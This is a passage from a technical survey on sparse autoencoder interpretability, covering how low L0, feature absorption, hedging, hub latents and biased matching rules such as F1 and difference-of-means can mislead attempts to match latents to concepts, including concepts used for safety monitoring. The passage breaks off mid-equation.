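A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a latent for every feature and still mix features together if too few latents may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests this on data generated from five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started at the correct solution, but training with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each took on part of it. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative part instead.

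A larger test had 50 features with a true L0 of 11. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve, which here would mean choosing the wrong dictionary. Every latent was affected at L0 = 5, whereas many were still correct at L0 = 18.

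The starting L0 mattered too. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many of its mistakes. Raising L0 and training a little longer may therefore not repair an SAE that was trained with too low an L0.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it indirectly from the SAE's decoder directions, which should be less perpendicular when latents mix the same features. In artificial data, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes also performed best around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

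The L0 value of 200 is less certain than the claim that very low values are harmful. For one Gemma layer, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this metric mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. An L0 of 200 also conflicts with the first-letter results on the same model, where single latents had the best F1 scores at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first 13 layers and 50 to 100 in the rest. One possible reason is that a probe with several latents can correct the false alarms of any one of them. The best L0 also differed between letters. In another Gemma SAE, at L0 = 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, so the right setting may differ from latent to latent.

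Raising L0 also has a drawback. Going from 50 to 200 quadruples the average number of latents active per token, and some of the added activations may come from dense latents, as they did when Gao and colleagues raised k.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to fix absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train one dictionary at several nested sizes simultaneously. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation vector on their own, a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss sums the reconstruction errors from all these levels.

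The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the parent latent and the outer level contains both. With the faithful code, the inner level fails to reconstruct the child's part of (1, 1), which gives an average error of 0.1. With the absorbed code, the parent latent is inactive and the inner level fails to reconstruct the whole vector, which gives an average error of 0.2. Absorption still reduces the average number of active latents per token by 0.1 at each level, so it lowers the total loss only if 0.2λ exceeds 0.1, or λ > 0.5. In an ordinary SAE, any positive λ would be enough.

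But the inner level is also a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. If the parent latent turns about 13° towards the child, the total error of the two levels falls from 0.1 to about 0.076, because the inner level's error falls by more than the outer level's rises. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the developers' summary of the method, reports "dramatically lower" rates of absorption and splitting on Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction was worse than with BatchTopK, but the language model's loss was similar when it ran on the reconstructed vectors. A separate study, *matryoshka sparse autoencoders*, tested the idea with randomly chosen level sizes. Absorption disappeared in artificial data but only decreased in a four-layer model trained on children's stories.

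Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso observe that hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to the parent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one. They propose giving the inner levels a smaller weight in the loss so that the two effects cancel. In artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 produced a nearly perfect dictionary. But a single weight cannot balance hedging and absorption for every family of features, because the amounts depend on how often each child occurs.

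They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five levels on Gemma 2 2B, using ten random seeds for each setting. Giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, splitting and one test of targeted interventions, and the absorption score was still good. A second intervention test, which should measure much the same ability, gave better results with larger inner weights, and they could not explain the disagreement.

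### Trees and other hierarchies

Other designs build the hierarchy into the activations. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) assigns each child latent to a parent and allows it to fire only when the parent fires. This rules out the absorbed code in the example, where the child latent is active and the parent is not. The constraint works only if each child is linked to the right parent. If the latent for "short" is under some other parent, or directly under the root, it can still fire without the "starts with S" latent and absorb that feature.

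The comparison used SAEs with 24,576 latents, trained on GPT-2 small at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK SAEs. With 6,144 latents, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other two, so they avoid at least part of the loss in reconstruction accuracy caused by the Matryoshka design.

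Their main drawback is dead latents, which arise because a child gets no training signal while its parent is inactive. Cao and colleagues periodically move dead children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. In a four-layer tree, this brought the share of dead latents close to zero, while 8% of the latents in one layer stayed dead without it. They still list the number of dead latents as a limitation and suggest a softer rule than switching children off completely when their parent is inactive.

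Matching-pursuit SAEs, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), choose latents one at a time, picking each to reduce the error left by the previous ones. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, they had the best reconstruction but were significantly worse than TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting, so better reconstruction again did not mean better latents.

*C²R* (2026) keeps an ordinary flat dictionary and adds a training term that rewards consistency between samples. Its premise is that sparsity objectives treat each input separately, so an SAE can encode the same feature differently on different inputs. The study reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

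### Do the hierarchies mean anything?

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of SAE on image data. For most of these SAEs, they built a graph by linking two latents whenever one was usually active when the other was. They then tested whether child latents were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were similar, and whether parents and children fired together consistently.

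Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. On activations from the image model CLIP, about 80 of the 2,120 latents in the TopK graph were at depth 3 or more, compared with about 2 of 1,012 for the Matryoshka design with nested dictionaries. A variant that nests sparsity levels instead, so that even a few active latents must give a usable reconstruction, had about 1,147 of 3,341 at depth 3 or more. In one of its families, chickens were correctly placed under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, but angels were also placed under birds.

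An SAE with a built-in hierarchy did worse at capturing hierarchy in meaning. Its parent and child latents fired together by design, but the children were generally no more specific than their parents, so forcing latents to fire together does not make one a more general version of the other. The comparison did not include Tree SAEs.

Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent latent stays active but its activation does not rise in proportion to the child's, and is often weaker when the child's is stronger. This resembles the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data. The Matryoshka designs reduced complete absorption but remained prone to the soft form. The test probably underestimates complete absorption, because a parent that is never active at the same time as its child would not be linked to it. The results come from images,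 and nobody has yet run the test on text.

Co-activation can also create false parent-child links. Cao and colleagues describe a dense latent that was active on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify. It looked like a parent of many narrower latents because it was active wherever they were. Even a latent for time expressions, such as "today" and "weekdays", had an apparent child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was weakly active on those words.

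They therefore also require the decoder directions of both latents to align with a probe for the child's concept. The dense latent does not meet this requirement, and neither does the link between time and politics. By this stricter standard, Tree SAEs contained many more valid pairs than the other designs, although their training objective encourages this same alignment.

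## Hub latents and the rules that match latents to concepts

A latent can look like the best match for many unrelated concepts, just as Cao and colleagues' dense latent looked like the parent of many narrower latents. Suppose a monitoring team finds that the same latent is the best match for fraud, poisons and stalking. The latent may represent something the three share, such as an intent to hurt someone. It may also have nothing to do with harm, and match all three because of the data or the formula used to rank the latents.

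### Counting the concepts a latent matches

Such latents have no standard name. As a working definition, a hub latent is one that a matching rule selects for many unrelated concepts. A matching rule is any procedure that assigns latents to a labelled concept, such as taking the highest F1 score or the highest cosine similarity. If $T_k(a)$ is the set of k latents that match concept a best, then

$$N_k(j) = |\{a : j \in T_k(a)\}|$$

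is the number of concepts for which latent j is among the top k. Suppose 100 concepts each selected 10 latents at random from a dictionary of 16,384. The average latent would have a count of 0.06, and the chance that any latent at all reached 5 would be about 1 in 10,000. A much higher count needs an explanation, provided the concepts are unrelated. A latent for "yellow" ought to match both "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".

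Measuring a latent's density doesn't require a list of concepts, and Sun and colleagues traced dense latents to a subspace of the activations. The number of concepts matched to a hub also depends on which concepts are tested, the labelled data and the matching rule. Switching from F1 to cosine similarity could make a hub disappear even if the model and the SAE stay the same.

A latent can be dense, polysemantic or a hub without being either of the others. A latent that tracks the distance from the last full stop might fire on 40% of tokens and have a single meaning, yet match none of the concepts on a safety team's list under a cosine rule. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a polysemantic latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. It is active on about 0.01% of tokens and would match two concepts at most. Suppose every harmful prompt in a team's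 data is an instruction and every benign prompt is a question. A latent that fires only on the opening verb of an instruction would then be a hub, because it would match fraud, poisons and stalking equally well, even though it is neither dense nor polysemantic.

### Partial evidence of hubs

No study seems to have counted the hubs in an SAE systematically, by taking a long list of unrelated concepts and reporting $N_k$ for every latent. Existing benchmarks could easily supply such a count. Naihin and Stambler describe the accuracy of the best single latent as the most direct test of whether one direction matches a human concept, and average it over eight datasets. That average would be the same whether eight different latents achieved those accuracies or one latent achieved them all.

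Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues come closest to a count in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025). They found the 50 latents with the highest mean activation for each label in a dataset, then divided the number of latents on every label's list by the number on at least one list. For news articles on four topics, the result was about 30% for the raw coordinates of Gemma 2 2B's final layer and about 10% for an SAE with 16,000 latents. At 10%, between 5 and 15 of each topic's 50 latents were shared by all four topics. The overlap was smaller with 65,000 latents.

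These shared latents are not necessarily hubs, because the ranking uses only texts that have the label. A latent that is strongly active on all English text would be on every list, but a rule that also used texts without the label might not select it.

Fereidouni and colleagues also measured whether a shared latent's activations differ in strength between labels. For a latent and k labels, their score is

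$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\text{pooled}) - \text{mean } H(\text{label})}{\log_2 k}}$$

where H is the entropy of the latent's activations, either pooled over all labels or for one label at a time. The score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every label and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. On the news articles, the average rose from 0.34 for the raw coordinates to 0.65 for the smaller SAE. A latent that is active at about 2 on sports articles and 8 on business articles is shared, but a detector could still use it to tell the two apart. However, Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any latent whose activations all come from one label, and a latent that fires on a single text meets that condition. Some of the SAE's advantage may therefore come from having many rare latents.

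*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) summarises a comparison that is more directly relevant to hubs. The comparison matched 17 concepts, such as deception and credibility, to SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. Each concept's best match had a cosine similarity between 0.51 and 0.84. At each of four layers, the summary lists six concepts and 25 "polysemantic SAE features". If each of these latents matched several of the six concepts, some could be hubs, but the summary doesn't explain how latents were classed as polysemantic or report how many concepts each one matched. Henry attributes the full analysis to a companion validation paper, which treats it as a consistency check on a single model.

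The similarities are far above chance, since the best of 16,384 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given concept. But the concept directions are unreliable for this model. When Henry estimated them separately from two halves of the data, the two versions had an average cosine of 0.76, compared with about 0.97 for seven other models. The comparison is a reason to look for hubs in Gemma 2 2B, but it doesn't show how many there are.

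### Hubness in nearest-neighbour search

Hubs are a familiar problem in nearest-neighbour search, where a program looks for the items most similar to a query. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a dataset was among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The counts were fairly even when the data had few dimensions, but with many dimensions some points were neighbours of very many others and a large number were neighbours of none.

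The reason lies in how distance works. The squared distance between a point x and a query q is

$$\|x - q\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|q\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot q$$

If the data are centred at the origin, the last term of the squared distance averages to zero over all queries, so points with small norms are closer to the queries on average than other points are. For independent coordinates, differences in squared norm grow at the same rate as the noise in the last term as dimensions are added, so central points remain the nearest neighbours of many queries. Cosine similarity ignores length, but if all the concept directions shared a component, any latent that also contained it would have a similar advantage.

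Several corrections exist. Subtracting the average from all vectors before comparing them removes much of the advantage. Mutual proximity replaces each distance with the probability that a random point would be farther away from both x and q. Cross-domain similarity local scaling, which researchers developed for word translation, lowers the score of any candidate that is close to everything. For concept a and latent j, it would be

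$$2\cos(a, j) - r(a) - r(j)$$

where r(j) is the latent's average cosine with its k nearest concepts and r(a) is the concept's average cosine with its k nearest latents. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.50 with each of three concepts, and a more specific latent has 0.45 with one of them and 0.05 with the other two. With k = 3, r is 0.50 for the hub and 0.18 for the specific latent. For the concept they compete over, the hub scores 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 and the specific latent scores 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. The term r(a) is the same for both, so the specific latent wins.

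Another option is to match each latent to only one concept, much as Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs. For most of the pairs they counted as shared, one-to-one pairing gave about the same similarity as matching each latent to its closest partner. The exceptions were latents whose closest partner already belonged to another pair.

All these corrections reduce the number of concepts matched to a hub latent, regardless of why it matched so many. Even a latent that really represented an intent to hurt someone would lose most of its matches.

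### How F1 favours dense latents

A matching rule can produce hubs even if the concept directions and the SAE are perfect. Suppose half the texts in a dataset contain a concept. A latent that is active on every text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. A latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.57. If this is the best latent for the concept, matching by F1 still selects the always-on latent, which contains no information about the concept. The rule would match the same always-on latent to every other concept that meets these conditions.

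More generally, consider a latent that fires on a share f of texts, independently of a concept that is present in a share p. Its precision is p and its recall is f, so its expected F1 is about

$$F_1 = \frac{2pf}{p + f}$$

which always rises with f.

| Share of texts on which the latent fires | Chance F1, concept in 50% of texts | Chance F1, concept in 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.010 |
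| 10% | 0.17 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.020 |

If a concept appears in a fraction p of texts, an always-on latent has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). A latent with perfect precision has an F1 of 2R/(1 + R), where R is its recall, so it scores higher than the always-on latent only if R is greater than p. When the concept is in 1% of texts, almost any latent with perfect precision scores higher. In a balanced dataset, it has to fire on more than half of the texts that contain the concept, and the narrow latents that splitting and absorption produce often don't.

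The relevant density is per text, not per token. The earlier latent that fired on 1% of tokens but in 63% of texts would have a chance F1 of 0.56 on balanced data, almost as high as the precise latent's.

Changing the balance between precision and recall can reverse the result. The general F score is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where P is precision and R is recall. With β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight, the always-on latent scores 0.56 and the precise one 0.77. On balanced data, a perfectly precise latent now needs a recall of only 0.2 to win. Chance scores still rise with density, however. Recall minus the false-alarm rate avoids the problem, since its expected value is zero for any latent that fires independently of the concept. By that measure the always-on latent scores 0 and the precise one 0.4.

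### Ranking by mean difference

Many researchers rank latents by their mean activation on positive examples minus their mean on negative ones. For instance, the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* scores 16,000 latents of a Gemma 2 2B SAE this way, using 2,000 sequences with a repeated pair of tokens and matched controls. It then investigates the latent with the highest score.

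An always-on latent with constant activation would do badly here, because its two means would be equal. The rule instead favours latents whose activations vary a lot. For a latent unrelated to the concept, the difference in means has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of its activations and the two n's are the numbers of positive and negative examples. A latent that fires with strength 10 on half of all texts has σ = 5. If it fired on 1% of texts, σ would be about 1. Dense, strongly active latents therefore produce the largest differences by accident.

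Suppose there are 100 examples of each kind, and a latent that tracks the concept has a difference of 0.5. The standard error for the dense latent is 0.71, so its measured difference has about a 24% chance of exceeding 0.5. With ten such latents whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.5 is about 94%. Only a few latents vary this much, so the same ones would keep appearing near the top of the list for unrelated concepts.

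More data reduces this noise but doesn't remove systematic differences between the two sets of texts. If the positive texts are slightly longer on average, a strongly active latent that responds to length will have a large difference in means. Dividing by the standard deviations, as Fang and colleagues do, puts latents on a common scale. If the useful latent has a standard deviation of 0.5, it scores 0.5, while the dense latent's accidental difference typically scores about 0.07. A latent that responds to length could still score well if the two sets differ consistently in length.

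### Matching a coalition of latents

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested matching rules on images. They used photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and photographs of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, to reconstruct the vectors that the image models CLIP and DINOv2 produce for each whole photograph. Their simplest rule matches each attribute to the latent with the highest F1. They point out that this rule can match several attributes to the same latent.

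Their main rule, called fully-binary matching pursuit, treats a latent as either active or inactive and builds a small coalition for each attribute:

1. Start with the set of images that have the attribute.
2. Select the latent whose active images best fit this set, according to an F score.
3. Remove from the set every image on which that latent is active.
4. Select another latent for the images that remain, and continue up to a maximum, usually three.
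5. Stop early if a new latent does not raise the F1 of the coalition, which counts as active whenever any of its latents is.

Suppose ten images have an attribute and ten do not. Latent A fires on four of the images with the attribute, latent B on four others, and latent C on all twenty. Selection by F1 picks C, which leaves no images with the attribute to match, so the final F1 is 0.67. Selection by F0.5 picks A and then B, which together reach an F1 of 0.89. Klotz and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the bird data, where selection by F1 started with higher scores but stopped improving earlier. They recommend F0.5 with up to three latents.

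Coalitions scored better than single latents for every type of SAE. Picking the latents with the highest individual F1 scores tends to add redundant ones. With ten latents from one SAE for the everyday scenes, that method's score fell to 0.08, while matching pursuit's stayed at 0.34.

A latent can belong to many coalitions, so this rule also permits hubs. Klotz and colleagues argue that sharing is easier to justify here, since "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" could all use a latent for yellow and add others for the part of the bird. But their coalitions combine latents with "or", so a coalition of "yellow" and "crown" would fire on anything yellow and on every visible crown. The rule is better suited to a concept that an SAE has split into separate cases than to one that requires two things at once.

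### Testing matches with edited images

A latent can match a concept well because it responds to the concept's usual surroundings. In one SAE, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one of them showed no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images, where the change might be from a plain belly to a striped one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object is removed.

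For each pair they record whether a coalition is active (1) or not (0) before and after the edit. The score is

$$T = \Delta_{added} - \Delta_{removed}$$

where each Δ is the average change in the coalition for the attribute that the edit adds or removes. In the belly example, the coalition for "striped" should go from 0 to 1 and the one for "plain" from 1 to 0. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where edits only remove things. An always-on latent contributes nothing because it is active in both pictures, so a hub that owes its matches to density alone fails this test.

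Wider dictionaries often matched the labels better but scored worse on edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the matching score rose with width for all four SAE types, then levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the edit score fell for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and it fell for JumpReLU SAEs at 4,096 latents. The edit score for Matryoshka SAEs kept improving until 2,048 latents but was lower overall. The declines were milder with DINOv2.

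One plausible explanation is that a wider dictionary has more latents for backgrounds and typical surroundings. Some of these will fit the labels in ordinary photographs but stay active when only the object is removed. Across all the SAEs for the scenes, the single-latent F1 score correlated negatively with the edit score. Choosing an SAE by how well its best latents match the labels would therefore have tended to pick one that responded less well to edits.

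Two details limit the results. First, Klotz and colleagues found that a matching rule based on activation strength nearly always did worse on edits, but the edit score records only whether latents switch on or off, which favors their rule. Second, they ignore strength deliberately because they consider a latent that encodes several concepts at different strengths insufficiently disentangled. Fereidouni and colleagues would give such a latent credit if the strengths were distinct enough, and a detector with a well-chosen threshold could use it too.

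Edits also affected coalitions for attributes that were not edited. These coalitions switched on or off in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes, which Klotz and colleagues consider low. Switches in opposite directions cancel out in the edit score, so a good average does not mean that an individual latent is stable. Imperfect editing may explain some of the switches, since reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that the automatic filter had not flagged.

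### Random baselines

With a larger dictionary, a matching rule is more likely to find a latent that fits a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect by applying their rules to an SAE with random weights. Its matching score rose steadily as the number of latents increased from 128 to 4,096, for both datasets and both image models. Because 32 latents are active per image, average density falls from 25% to 0.8% over that range, so the rise does not come from latents becoming denser on average. Klotz and colleagues subtract this baseline from the trained SAE's score at each width. This corrects the overall score, but a particular hub's matches could still be due to its density, because the untrained SAE may not contain a latent that fires as often.

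Some other measures do not score trained SAEs clearly higher than untrained ones. One common score for whether a latent has a single meaning, based on how similar the images that activate it are to one another, barely differed between the two. Another score, which measures whether similar images remain similar after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE.

One can also randomise the model instead of the SAE. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, did this to study cross-talk, the amount that a linear readout of one latent picks up from the others. For F latents in d dimensions, the mean squared cross-talk cannot be lower than

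$$W = \frac{F - d}{d(F - 1)}$$

With 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, this gives a typical overlap of about 0.02 between two latents. Random directions came within 0.05% of this limit, so being close to it doesn't show that a dictionary has learned efficiently. Forty released matrices, including 24 SAE decoders, were between 0.6% and 20% above it. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of a language model with random weights, the excess was at most 0.65% in all ten layers they compared. The larger excess in ordinary SAEs therefore seems to come from what the model has learned.

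Borobia and colleagues prove that the excess measures how unevenly cross-talk affects the latents. Some latents in a trained dictionary pick up considerably more cross-talk than others, which may make them more likely to match several concepts, although the paper did not test matching. The same control, an SAE trained on a random model, could also be used to study hubs directly. A hub that also appears in this SAE cannot depend on anything the model has learned. It could still reflect the text, since even a random model's activations contain information about which tokens are present.

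### Polysemanticity that ordinary tests miss

A hub can also be a single latent with several unrelated meanings. Automated tests usually check whether a written description predicts when a latent fires, but they miss a second meaning if it is rare. If a latent fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, a random sample of text may contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates would appear perfect.

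Zhang and Wang's test, DAME, also uses activation strength. A language model judge is given three new examples, with low, medium and high activation for the latent, and must rank them by activation using only the latent's written description. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Zhang and Wang also group latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token, because errors in dominant latents affect more of what the SAE represents.

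Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference was significant for five of the seven SAE types. The exceptions were Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, where the judge was slightly more accurate on the dominant latents. Zhang and Wang suggest that the high L0 of these SAEs may be the reason. An ordinary yes-or-no test can miss the difference, as it did on two SAEs where DAME found gaps of 12 and 9.5 percentage points on the same latents.

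Dominant latents also tend to fire more often, so density might explain the result. To check, Zhang and Wang paired each dominant latent with a less dominant one from the same SAE that fired about equally often. The gap did not shrink. It was 1.6 points before matching, 2.0 points with a looser matching standard that kept 86% of the dominant latents, and 2.5 points with the strictest standard, which kept 55%.

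Density alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, but polysemanticity may not explain it either. A latent that tracks position in a sentence has one meaning, yet a language model could easily miss that meaning when reading examples. On six SAEs, the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions and which one judged them. In public SAEs for three Qwen3 models, the dominant quarter did worse in only 42% to 50% of cases, no more often than expected if dominance made no difference.

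Artificial data with known concepts avoids the problem of descriptions. There, Zhang and Wang score a latent by

$$\frac{r - p}{1 - p}$$

where r is its precision for a concept and p is the share of examples with the concept. The earlier latent that fired on 60 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 900 benign ones would score (0.75 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.72. Any latent that fires independently of the concept scores zero on average, whatever its density, so this score does not share F1's bias. They chose the best concept for each latent on half of the data and computed the score on the other half, which prevents a lucky match from counting twice. In 210 SAEs, dominant latents scored about 0.09 and the others about 0.105. In a related test on 105 of those SAEs, the dominant latents correlated better with the presence of either of two concepts than with any single one.

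Several latents can have similar decoder directions, which further complicates a cosine rule. In one of Zhang and Wang's examples, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Both were active on only 7 of the 366 tokens where at least one fired, but their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word. A rule based on F1 would treat these latents as almost unrelated, but a rule based on cosine similarity could easily select both for the same concepts, so hubs may come in groups.

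### Telling a shared feature from an artifact

The simplest check on a matching rule is to shuffle the concept labels across texts and apply the rule again. The latents keep their densities and variances but lose any connection with the concepts. If a latent that matched 30 of 100 concepts still matches about 30 after shuffling, its count is due to the rule. Each text's labels should stay together in the shuffle, so that concepts that often occur together still do. A latent that matches one of them by accident will then often match the other too, as in the real data. Shuffling each concept separately would make high accidental counts look rarer than they are.

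Shuffling the labels cannot detect a fault in the data. In the example where all harmful prompts are instructions, shuffling also breaks the connection between the labels and the form of the prompt. The latent for instructions would lose its matches, so it would look like a real shared feature.

A density-matched control compares the hub with other latents in the same SAE that fire about as often. If the hub matches 30 concepts and those latents match 28 on average, the hub's count is typical for its density. If they match only one or two, density doesn't explain the hub's count. The control should match latents on density per text if the rule scores them per text.

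Contrasting text can identify generic latents before latents are matched to concepts. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) looked for biology latents by comparing a biology textbook with textbooks on world history and geology. This helped them discard latents for grammar, formatting and general textbook style. A safety team could similarly use benign instructions on many subjects to identify the latent for instructions.

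Editing one attribute at a time is a stronger test because it keeps the rest of the text fixed. For example, a team could change the purpose of a request about chemicals from cleaning a drain to poisoning someone, and leave it as an instruction. The activation of a latent for instructions would not change, while a latent for intent to hurt someone should become active. That latent should also become active when the same intent is added to a request about money or someone's address. These edits also help distinguish a shared feature from polysemanticity. A latent that responds separately to poisons and to stalking might already fire on a harmless question about poisons, in which case changing the purpose would make little difference.

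Text is harder to edit cleanly than pictures. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that changes in the set of active latents do not match how much people think the meaning has changed. A latent may therefore switch on after an edit for reasons largely unrelated to the concept. Each edit needs a control that changes a similar amount of text but leaves the concept unchanged, and the latent should respond much more often to the real edits than to the controls.

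## How estimating a concept direction can produce false matches

A team that matches latents by cosine similarity uses labelled texts to estimate a single direction for the concept, then picks the latent with the nearest decoder direction, without checking when each latent fires. If the estimated direction is wrong, the team will pick the wrong latent even if the SAE is perfect. If the estimates for many concepts are wrong in the same way, they can all match the same latent.

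### Patterns and filters

One can estimate two directions for a concept. Its pattern is the change in the activation vector when the concept is present, and its filter is the set of weights that best detects it. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the difference with two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). But the signal affects only the first sensor, so its pattern is (1, 0).

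In an SAE, a latent's encoder direction is a filter. Its decoder direction is a pattern, because it is what the latent adds to the reconstructed vector. A team that searches the decoder directions for a match to a concept therefore needs the concept's pattern.

The difference of means is an estimate of the pattern. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reaches it from another starting point, by predicting each coordinate of the activation vector from the concept label. With yes-or-no labels, the answer is the difference between the two class means. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates the filter instead:

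$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. Multiplying by its inverse is a form of whitening, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that whitening a difference-of-means probe in this way makes it equivalent to LDA.

In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first coordinate carries information about the class. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first coordinate and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. Because the noise tends to have opposite signs in the two coordinates, adding twice the second coordinate to the first cancels much of it.

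| Estimator | What it computes | Direction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | μ₊ − μ₋ | (1, 0) |
| LDA | Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) | (1, 2) |
| Logistic regression | Weights that best predict the label | Near (1, 2) with ample data, nearer (1, 0) with a strong penalty on large weights |

Suppose a dictionary has latents with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The filter (1, 2) has a cosine of 0.45 with the first and 0.89 with the second, so the search returns the second latent, which carries no information about the class. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix avoids this false match. The product is (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0), which has the same direction as the pattern.

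*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as the difference of means rotated by the inverse covariance. The filter and the difference of means are certain to point in the same direction only if activations vary equally in every direction, and those of language models do not.

### Why the better classifier can give the worse match

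Henry compared three estimators on 17 concepts in six models, with 400 training texts and 100 test texts for each combination. The mean AUROC was 0.965 for the difference of means, 0.998 for logistic regression and 0.997 for LDA. Most of the gap came from the 22 cases where the difference of means scored below 0.95, which mainly involved deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. Logistic regression added 0.119 in those cases, but only 0.002 where the difference of means already reached 0.99.

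This is a good reason to prefer a trained classifier for detecting a concept, but it is of little help in choosing which direction to look up in a dictionary. In the two-coordinate example, the difference of means is exactly the right pattern, yet its correlation with the class is only 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the filter. A low AUROC may therefore mean that the pattern is wrong, or only that there is a lot of noise along it.

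A third approach takes matched pairs of texts, subtracts the activation vectors within each pair, and uses the leading principal component of the differences. If μ is the mean difference and C the covariance of the differences, this is the leading eigenvector of

$$C + \mu\mu^\top$$

When the mean pair difference, μ, is long compared with the variation between pairs, the first principal component of the uncentered differences is close to the difference of means. But if μ has length 1 and the differences have a variance of 4 along some unrelated direction, the principal component is that unrelated direction. Henry found the two methods nearly equivalent overall, with an AUROC gap below 0.01. However, in the 26 of 204 comparisons where their directions had a cosine below 0.90, the principal component scored 0.139 lower.

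One could test these estimators directly as matching rules by applying each to the same labels and recording which latent it selects. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares five supervised estimators, including logistic regression and LDA, but excludes SAEs because they do not start from a given concept. Henry matched 17 concepts to SAE latents using the difference of means. It is an open question whether a classifier's weights would have selected the same latents.

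### A component that every direction shares

Even the right kind of estimator can produce a hub. Suppose the estimated direction for concept i is

$$v_i = 2c + u_i$$

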